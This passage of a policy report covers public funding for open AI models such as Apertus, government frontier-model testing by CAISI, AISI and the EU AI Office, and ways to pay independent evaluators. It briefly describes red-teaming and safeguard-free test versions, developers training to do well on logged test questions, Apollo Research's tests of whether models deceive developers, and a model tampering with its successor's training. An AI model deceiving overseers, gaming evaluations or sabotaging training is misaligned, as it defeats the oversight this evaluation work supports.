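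### Switzerland's Apertus

Researchers at two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the model Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) that the government already owned. Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the larger has about a fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. A standard rule of thumb gives the cost of such a run in arithmetic operations:

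6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100-class chip does perhaps 300 to 400 trillion useful operations a second, so the run would take 4 to 6 million chip-hours and cost $12–18 million at $3 an hour. It would occupy all the H100-class chips at NAIRR's federal sites for about five months. The estimate leaves out staff, data preparation and the exploratory runs, which could easily cost more than the run itself.

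When Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said the aim was trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, and that the developers never meant Apertus to beat commercial models. According to CSCS (2026), the new version can also take in images and audio, and is better at reasoning and using other software. The team has added 16 compact models for weaker hardware and plans regular updates. Swiss academics can use version 1.5 through CSCS, and the public can try it through a service run by Public AI.

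Apertus users mostly have reasons to avoid a commercial supplier. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with a version of the small Apertus model that a local company fine-tuned for the canton, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. A news site in Basel runs Apertus on its own machines and uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. Several company models would probably do these jobs as well or better, but with Apertus, users can inspect the training data and rely on a public institution to maintain the model.

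### The ATOM Project

The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, calls for a much larger effort. Lambert started it in August 2025 as a campaign to gather support, not to raise money. It argued that the US needs at least one laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more H100s, because China already had five or more laboratories releasing strong open models. Early supporters included OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, according to It's FOSS's *Can America Catch Up?*.

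Slashdot reported Lambert's estimate that access to 10,000 leading chips would cost at least $100 million. That figure is low, because $100 million would rent the chips for only about seven months at $2 per chip-hour, and a full year at $3 would cost $263 million. In a month, the laboratory would use more chip-hours than Apertus's final run probably took.

The campaign's evidence is mostly about which models people use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. By February 2026, 70% of newly published adaptations were based on a Chinese model.

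Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated software can fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company that installs a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download. But the share of new adaptations moved the same way, and so did traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The Chinese lead is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

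These figures less clearly support the case for a laboratory with 10,000 chips. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which a much smaller laboratory could train, account for about three-quarters of the downloads, and Qwen's lead comes largely from its small models. The large open models that American companies have released have done well. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as the benchmark for models of their size.

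The better argument for more chips concerns post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that the complete process is quickly becoming too expensive for open researchers. Researchers who cannot afford to reproduce it can study only increasingly outdated versions of companies' methods. Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, an organisation for open research on frontier AI, so he has a stake in funding for this work.

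### Choosing what to pay for

At $3 per chip-hour, the $152 million for OMAI would buy about 1,000 allocations of 50,000 chip-hours each. That many projects could cover far more questions than one institute can, but most would need a well-documented model to work on, and none could train a large one alone. A shared model and small grants therefore make each other more useful. Families of small models are a cheap way to start, since pretraining even the largest Olmicro model took fewer chip-hours than a 50,000-hour NAIRR allocation provides, though it used newer chips.

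Relying on one organisation is risky, as the departures from Ai2 showed. A funder can reduce the risk by supporting two teams and requiring them to publish data, code and checkpoints as they go, so that others can continue the work if staff leave. Supporting a second team costs more and divides scarce expertise. For a government that can afford only one serious attempt, prompt publication is probably the better protection.

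A public model that trails the frontier is good enough for studying many questions about memory, training data and how abilities develop, but it is poorly suited to research on abilities it lacks, such as breaking into a defended network. Researchers can develop a method on a fully open model and then try it on a strong open-weight one, though they will not know what data the second model was trained on. Turing Post reports that Lambert himself does not expect open models to catch up with closed ones and values them mainly for exploring new ideas.

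Public money would be wasted on a model that only competed with the open weights companies give away. Those weights are only months behind the best closed models, and many come with generous licences. But a company can change its terms or stop releasing weights. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires a separate agreement from businesses that earn more than $20 million by running the model for others. Meta's return to open weights in October, which Interconnects welcomed as the comeback of American open models, showed how much the supply depends on a few companies' plans. Public funders get the most for their money by funding what companies rarely publish: complete training data, checkpoints and records of failed experiments.

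A funder that pays for an open release shares responsibility for the model, because it cannot take the weights back. More capable models should undergo more testing before release. Olmicro adds little to what stronger free models already allow, so a brief check would do, but a model from a laboratory with 10,000 chips should face the same tests as a company's. Publishing the training data makes some of this testing easier, because outsiders can search the data for private records or dangerous instructions. It also makes it easier to restore material the developer left out, because the code and most of the data are already available. The grant should therefore cover testing from the start, by people outside the team that built the model. Setting aside 2% of an award the size of OMAI's would provide about $3 million.

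## Government bodies that test frontier models

Governments already pay for some outside testing of companies' models. CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK examine many of the strongest closed models before release, with the developers' consent. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers to examine models that companies offer in Europe. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it has done most of its work under the old name.

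### How a pre-release test works

CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

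In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow government staff to test models before and after release and to do research with the developers, in classified settings if necessary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

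The developer then gives the testers access. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that testers need both the version of the model that customers will get and one that answers any request, including harmful ones. If the customer version refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. They use the unrestricted version to find out what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, and the customer version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past. NIST reports that developers also often give CAISI models with reduced or missing safeguards.

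AISI also asks to fine-tune the model, because an attacker might, and to talk to the developer's own testers before and during the work.

AISI and the developers whose models it tests both have secrets to protect. AISI gives each company and each test a code name and allows only named staff access. It also wants developers to promise not to log its questions, because a developer that kept them could train its next model to do well on the same test.

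AISI prepares most of the work before the model arrives. It writes the methods, scoring rules and a draft report, and senior researchers review them. This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder for anyone to pick a convenient measure after seeing the results.

The tests themselves range from automated questions to experiments with people. In an automated test, the model answers hundreds of questions or tries to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, and software scores it. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get dangerous help from it. A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI's 2024 plan arranged these methods in three levels:

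| Level | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Write prompts and attacks for this particular model, with some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with a human uplift study | Several weeks |

A worrying result at one level leads to testing at the next. That saves effort, but if a light test misses a dangerous ability, nobody runs the test that would have found it. AISI called this an open scientific question.

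If there is time, the developer hears the findings before release and decides how to respond, for example by strengthening its safeguards. Neither CAISI nor AISI approves or rejects the model, and AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young to certify any model as safe.

Few other people see the full report. Staff from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and comment through a task force called TRAINS. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what developers and researchers may learn about the separate classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. The public sees only what the agency or the developer chooses to publish, often a few paragraphs in the document that accompanies a new model.

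Those documents suggest that AISI has found more vulnerabilities than CAISI. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos both list several that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But CAISI may have found some that the government didn't share.

Once an open-weight model's weights are public, testers don't need the developer's agreement to test it, but the developer can no longer withhold the model if they find a serious problem. The developer could avoid this by inviting testers in before publishing the weights.

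### Money, staff and legal powers

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $55 million a year. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the total at about $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. The $55 million figure probably describes NIST's AI research as a whole, since the centre's own appropriation is capped at $10 million.

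Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff. An Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the funding figure at about eight times. AP leaves out the loan, so the two comparisons are fairly consistent, and they imply that AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year.

The EU AI Office differs from both mainly in its legal powers. Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and access to it, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

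| Body | Money | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a release? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million in 2026 | No | No | Assessments of Chinese models, guidance on testing |
| AISI | Roughly $80–90 million a year | No | No | Research and some test results, on open and closed models |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes | It doesn't approve releases, but the Commission can order a withdrawal | Guidance and a code of practice for developers |

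An order to withdraw would do little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

The US government can also block a model, though not through CAISI. In June, it used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but the results had little influence on the decision. A small group of senior officials and business leaders with access to the president debated the decision among themselves. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration will regulate AI.

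More money would let CAISI run more tests but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the results. AISI can't compel developers either, but it has more influence inside its own government, partly because it works closely with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

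The halt was only partial. NIST lists CAISI assessments of three Chinese open-weight models that came out in June or later: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also lists advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published a chemistry test called DualChem in October through a partnership with the centre.

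The recent model assessments on NIST's list all cover Chinese models. CAISI has published nothing comparable about the American models it tests under its agreements. Its assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study both.

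This leaves the public with reports on the models that outsiders can most easily test themselves. Outsiders can't test an American closed model before its release unless the developer gives them access, and even afterwards they can't get the version without safeguards, so it matters more when CAISI publishes nothing about a closed model.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A report that explained how to get a working attack out of a model would help attackers, and companies would stop sharing unreleased products if their trade secrets leaked. But a short public summary could give the score, the kind of access the testers had and whether the developer fixed the problem, without describing the attack method.

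Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by his office, explains that other researchers build on the centre's findings and that businesses learn which models have security flaws. Budd also praised CAISI's earlier public work on DeepSeek. Khanna, who also wants more openness at CAISI, is a Democrat, so the position has some support in both parties.

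### Independence from companies and from the government

Public funding makes a tester less dependent on the companies it tests. A private evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose a client, but CAISI gets its budget from Congress. CAISI still needs the companies' cooperation, because a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse to share the next model.

CAISI looks for dangers in American models, but its other duties tie it to the companies that make them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes it the industry's main contact in the government and directs it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

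Leadership turnover was another weakness at CAISI in 2026, and public funding does not fix it. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, a company whose models CAISI tests. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since.

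In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

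Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, though AP found no case of an altered result. Others told AP that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The June episode supports both views. CAISI had little influence within the Commerce Department, so moving closer to the decision-makers might help, but its staff would then answer to one of the officials who had stopped it from publishing.

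AISI publishes results that embarrass large companies even though it is part of the British government and its leaders include a prime ministerial adviser, so distance from politicians can't fully explain a tester's openness. But British ministers could restrict it too. A government tester is safer when the law specifies who may dismiss its director, on what grounds, and how soon it must publish its findings. An official who wanted to withhold a report would then have to give a reason that others could challenge.

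AP compares CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. That agency also sets safety standards, so carmakers can't ignore its findings. CAISI is not required to publish its findings and cannot set binding standards.

### Proposals for reform

Some proposals from Congress and outside groups to strengthen CAISI would mainly give it a secure legal footing, while others would create something much larger.

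| Proposal | Main change | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Moves CAISI out of NIST and lets it license private auditors | $100 million | Discussion draft, stalled |
| "CAISI+" | Expands testing and adds secure computers and an emergency role | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Proposal by the Federation of American Scientists |
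| National AI Laboratory | Creates a research centre outside the civil service | A few tens of millions a year for a small version | Proposal by the Federation of American Scientists |

#### The bills in Congress

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and make it harder to abolish. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more powers.

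The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer explains that a procedural rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. The bill would only authorize that spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately each year.

After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again.

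Obernolte also drafted the Great American AI Act with Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require frontier developers to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's advice. It would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats objected was too broad. Their opposition all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress, according to Transformer, although its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

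#### A larger centre

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, published the two larger plans. One of them, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would expand CAISI to 80 to 150 technical staff. CAISI's director would become the president's main adviser on AI risks and could put urgent warnings in the daily intelligence briefing. This would have given CAISI a say in the Fable decision. It would also bring the centre closer to the White House, so the plan would strengthen the testers' influence more than their independence.

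Much of the plan concerns security. Some tests require access to model weights, and a government computer holding the weights of several companies' best models would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. FAS therefore wants a facility cut off from all other networks and secure against attacks by the most capable states. It cites research suggesting that 128 to 512 leading chips would be enough. Renting that many would cost about $3–13 million a year at $3 per chip per hour, so most of the money would go to the building, its security and the staff.

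FAS also suggests studying whether the centre needs new legal powers, such as a right to access models or to demand information after an accident. A right of access would close the largest gap in the present system, which is that developers can avoid testing by declining to sign an agreement.

#### A national laboratory

Government pay makes it hard to hire people who can do this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times that limit or more. The laboratory it proposes would avoid those limits as a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs under a long-term government contract, as Caltech does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

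Such a laboratory would be somewhat better protected from political pressure than CAISI. A president could not dismiss its researchers directly, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) expects that the freedom to publish would attract people who would not join the civil service. But the Commerce Department would still set the laboratory's goals and could decline to renew its contract. FAS's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar role for existing centres. They would check the NSA's classified assessments, since the agency now both helps write the standard and decides which models meet it.

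The main drawback of a new laboratory is how long it would take to set up. Recent centres of this kind took 12 to 18 months, so one announced today would open between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. The leading models will have changed several times by then. Raising CAISI's budget would help sooner, even if the agency still couldn't match industry salaries.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, AP reports. The company would benefit because government experts would find faults in its models at public expense. But a stronger CAISI would also be better able to contradict OpenAI's claims about its own products, if it could publish its findings.

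### Would required tests create queues?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that a federal AI agency would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that license drivers and are notorious for long waits. He predicts that models would queue for testing and approval while China, which would not accept the same limits, moved ahead. Kahn (2026) reports this argument in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* and replies that many regulated industries do well. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow many rules.

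The restaurant comparison is a better answer to Sacks's other charge, that Anthropic wants safety rules to shut out competitors. It doesn't address queues, because a restaurant doesn't need an inspector's approval for each new dish.

The available evidence suggests that the tests themselves are fairly quick. AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for most tests and several weeks for the deepest. CAISI and AISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities the same month Moonshot launched the model, so the assessment took about two weeks at most. Executive Order 14409 asks developers for up to 30 days of early access, and an earlier draft reportedly asked for 90. These figures are better evidence for light or partial tests than for deep ones, and neither CAISI nor AISI has published its average time.

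But Sacks is right that a queue can grow much longer than the test. Suppose that one team tests one model at a time and takes two weeks on average, with models arriving at random and some tests running much longer than others. A standard formula then gives the average wait before a test begins:

wait = test time × share of time the team is busy ÷ share of time it is free

| Models a year | Share of time the team is busy | Average wait before the test |
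|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 2 weeks |
| 21 | 80% | 8 weeks |
| 23 | 90% | 18 weeks |

Under these assumptions, ten more models a year lengthen the wait from two weeks to four months. If a second team shared the same 23 models, each developer would wait about four days on average. The risk of queues is therefore a good reason to give testers spare capacity but only a weak argument against testing.

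That capacity is cheap by industry standards. If CAISI completed all of its roughly 40 evaluations after its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. At that rate, each would have cost roughly $400,000 to $600,000 even if evaluations had used its entire budget of $10–15 million a year. Deeper tests would cost more, but a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

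In the best-known American delays of 2026, the government held up GPT-5.6 before approving it and blocked Fable and Mythos after Anthropic had released them. Neither delay came from a testing queue, and CAISI played little or no part in either. Officials had published no standard for companies to meet and had no deadline for answering them. An agency with clear rules might have been quicker. Sacks's supporters could reply that an administration willing to act so abruptly shouldn't get more power over releases, which is a reason to limit that power by law.

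The comparison with China depends on how much time a test adds. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, and thirty days is between a seventh and a quarter of that gap. A developer loses the full thirty days only if it has finished its own checks and is ready to release. Testers can start earlier on a nearly finished version, as AISI has considered, but they then have to confirm that the final model behaves the same way. The developer can also keep using the model internally and training the next one, so a later release doesn't delay its research by the same amount.

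A fixed time limit would prevent the worst queues. If the testers hadn't finished within 30 days, the developer could release the model. For a closed model this is a tolerable risk, because testing can continue after release and the company can still act on the results. For an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones, it would make more sense to finish the tests before anyone can download the weights, even if that takes more than 30 days.

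## Paying for independent evaluation outside government

A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator can reward mild findings with another contract and respond to harsh ones by hiring someone else. It doesn't have to threaten the evaluator, because an evaluator with few clients knows what it could lose. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees.

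Six AI companies are hiring auditors under rules that leave this conflict of interest in place. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitment is voluntary and has no deadline for finishing an audit.

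Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Enron case shows why the omission matters.

### What the Gujarat trial found

The best evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants. The trial covered 473 plants in two cities, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development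 programmes. The researchers left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233 to a new one with four differences:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the reports.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reporting.

Auditors in the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. In response, the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

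The trial tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment, the rechecks and the bonus each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied only the central pool might get a much smaller effect. The plants also had a legal limit to meet, whereas a company can ignore its auditor's findings under the White House accord without legal penalty.

AI risk is harder to recheck than pollution. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but how much a model would help someone make a bioweapon is a matter of judgement, and competent evaluators might disagree. A second evaluator can still rerun the tests on the same version of the model, compare the scores, and find out whether the report left out an unwelcome result.

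### Six ways to pay an evaluator

Evaluators already work under direct contracts, donations and government grants. The pooled fund, the clearinghouse and the use of federal research centres are proposals.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the results | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the public if the contract allows | The evaluator wants the next contract |
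| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Usually the public | The developer refuses access, or the donor loses interest |
| Government grant | Taxpayers | Officials and expert reviewers | Usually the public | Awards are slow, and a new government can cancel them |
| Pooled fund | Developers together | An independent fund | Depends on the fund's rules | Developers stop contributing |
| Clearinghouse | Developers, through a fee | The clearinghouse | Depends on its rules | Developers don't opt in, or politicians influence it |
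| Federally funded research centre | Taxpayers | The sponsoring agency | Government agencies, with much of it classified | The centre avoids upsetting its sponsor |

#### Direct contracts

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had paid some outside consultants and that their pay did not depend on their findings. This protects an evaluator's fee for the current job, but the evaluator may still worry about being hired again.

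Contracts can also restrict what the evaluator examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The developer can substantially influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator might test a model's cyber skills honestly and thoroughly under a contract that leaves out biology, and customers could wrongly assume that a good result applies to the whole model.

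Direct contracts are quick, however, and the developer that pays for the test also provides access to the model. They work well for helping the developer find and fix problems, but they give outsiders weaker evidence that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose improving them with standard terms, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

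#### Philanthropy

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need developers as clients. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is more than four times CAISI's funding for 2026, although METR may spend it over several years. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on testing AI capabilities. The British and American government institutes had already used tests funded by an earlier round of its grants to evaluate Anthropic and OpenAI models before release.

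Donors choose what to test as well as who does the testing. Open Philanthropy wanted tests of capabilities relevant to global catastrophes, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks. A test of whether chatbots give teenagers harmful advice would need another funder. Donors may also own shares in AI companies, so they should disclose their interests as evaluators do.

Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field. METR's success suggests that the best-known groups can now raise a lot of money, but a newer group with a different approach may not be able to.

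#### Government grants

There is a strong economic case for public money to develop the tests themselves. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark as a product that benefits many people who don't pay for it. Customers, regulators and rival developers can all use the scores, but the organisation that makes the test captures only a fraction of that value, which they call α. It keeps investing until

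α × social benefit of the next dollar = the dollar it costs

If α is one fifth, the organisation stops when another dollar of work would still bring society five dollars of benefit. A grant can pay for the work beyond that point.

The model also implies that the cost of good tests will rise faster and faster as AI improves. Developers learn little from questions that every leading model answers correctly, and few experts can write questions hard enough to replace them. A grant programme with a fixed budget would therefore buy fewer useful tests each year. Esposito and Zhang recommend sustained public or quasi-public funding. They also recommend keeping the questions in current use secret and the procedures open.

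A research council usually asks independent experts to choose among applicants, so developers have little influence on the decision. But governments can be unreliable funders, as the National Science Foundation's cancelled grants show. A grant also gives the researcher no right to access a company's internal systems or information, so grants work best for building tests and studying models that are already public.

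#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent nonprofit that would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been about $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

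The fund would set minimum qualifications, approve testing methods and rotate evaluators so that none worked with the same company for too long. Evaluators could use a protected channel to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

An evaluator who upset one contributor would still have work from the fund. If six companies contributed equally and the offended one left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, whereas a contractor with one main client could lose nearly all of its income. The six might still all prefer lenient evaluators and jointly pressure the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, so the nonprofit's board would need enough outsiders to resist that pressure. Making the contribution compulsory would also stop companies from threatening to leave.

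#### An accrediting clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would set standards for private auditors, accredit them and assign them to developers. Developers that opt in would pay a fee. This comes closest to the Gujarat design because a neutral body would both assign the auditors and handle the payments. The draft Great American AI Act is weaker on this point because developers could choose their own licensed auditor.

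The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. Partly for this reason, it calls for private auditors to do the testing under government supervision. But a president who could pressure an agency's testers could also pressure the clearinghouse that accredits the auditors. Assigning auditors at random would help, because officials couldn't pick a friendly auditor for a favoured company, though they could still decide which auditors were accredited.

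Brundage and colleagues instead suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. That would put some distance between politicians and individual decisions.

AI has far fewer qualified auditors than accountancy. If only four organisations can assess how a model behaves during training and two of them already work for the developer, only two remain for random assignment. Accreditation rules that only the big accountancy firms can afford to meet would make the shortage worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

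#### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate some existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess frontier models. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They also have the secure buildings and cleared staff that classified tests need.

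Using these centres would add a step to the government's own process, which would take more time and money. The proposal treats this as manageable because the centres already exist. But they depend on the agencies that sponsor them, and may hesitate to say that a sponsor's standard is wrong. Much of their work would also be secret. They suit tests with a national security purpose, but customers and independent researchers would still need an evaluator that can publish its results.

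### What a levy would cost each developer

Evaluators rarely publish their prices, so these estimates are rough. CAISI's budget and pace of work imply a cost of at most $400,000 to $600,000 per evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. If each person-year costs $500,000, including pay, computing and overheads, the assessment costs $1 million.

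Suppose a fund covers six developers, and each needs four pre-release tests and four longer assessments a year. The fund also pays for someone to repeat one in five evaluations, modeled on the Gujarat rechecks, and spends 10% on administration.

| Item | Number a year | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | 24 | $0.5 million | $12 million |
| Longer assessments | 24 | $1 million | $24 million |
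| Repeats of one in five | About 10 | $0.5–1 million | $7.2 million |
| Administration | | 10% of the above | $4.3 million |
| All costs | | | $47.5 million |

Split equally, the levy comes to about $7.9 million per developer, less than 3% of the $288 million cost of an illustrative frontier training run. If evaluations cost twice as much, each developer would pay about $16 million.

Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05% would more than cover the first estimate. Even the smallest contribution under their proposal, from a company with $19 billion of capital spending, would be $9.5 million. A percentage levy would also make the fund grow with the industry, which would help it keep up with the rising cost of good tests. However, a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company has little capital spending, so a fair levy would count rented computing too.

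A company with $100 billion of capital spending would pay more than five times as much as the one with $19 billion, though both might get the same number of tests. That is easier to defend than an equal fee because smaller frontier developers would find an equal fee much harder to pay. The levy could exempt universities and start-ups whose models are well behind the frontier.

A new fund would probably run short of qualified evaluators before it ran short of money. The 24 longer assessments alone would take 48 person-years of work each year from people whom AI companies also want to hire. The fund might have to start with fewer assessments and spend some of its early income on training evaluators.

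### Why money without access is not enough

An evaluator with a generous grant and an ordinary customer account can find out how a closed model answers questions. It can't find out whether the company ignored a warning during training, or whether staff use a stronger version with fewer safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why even a test of the finished model before release is insufficient:

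1. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
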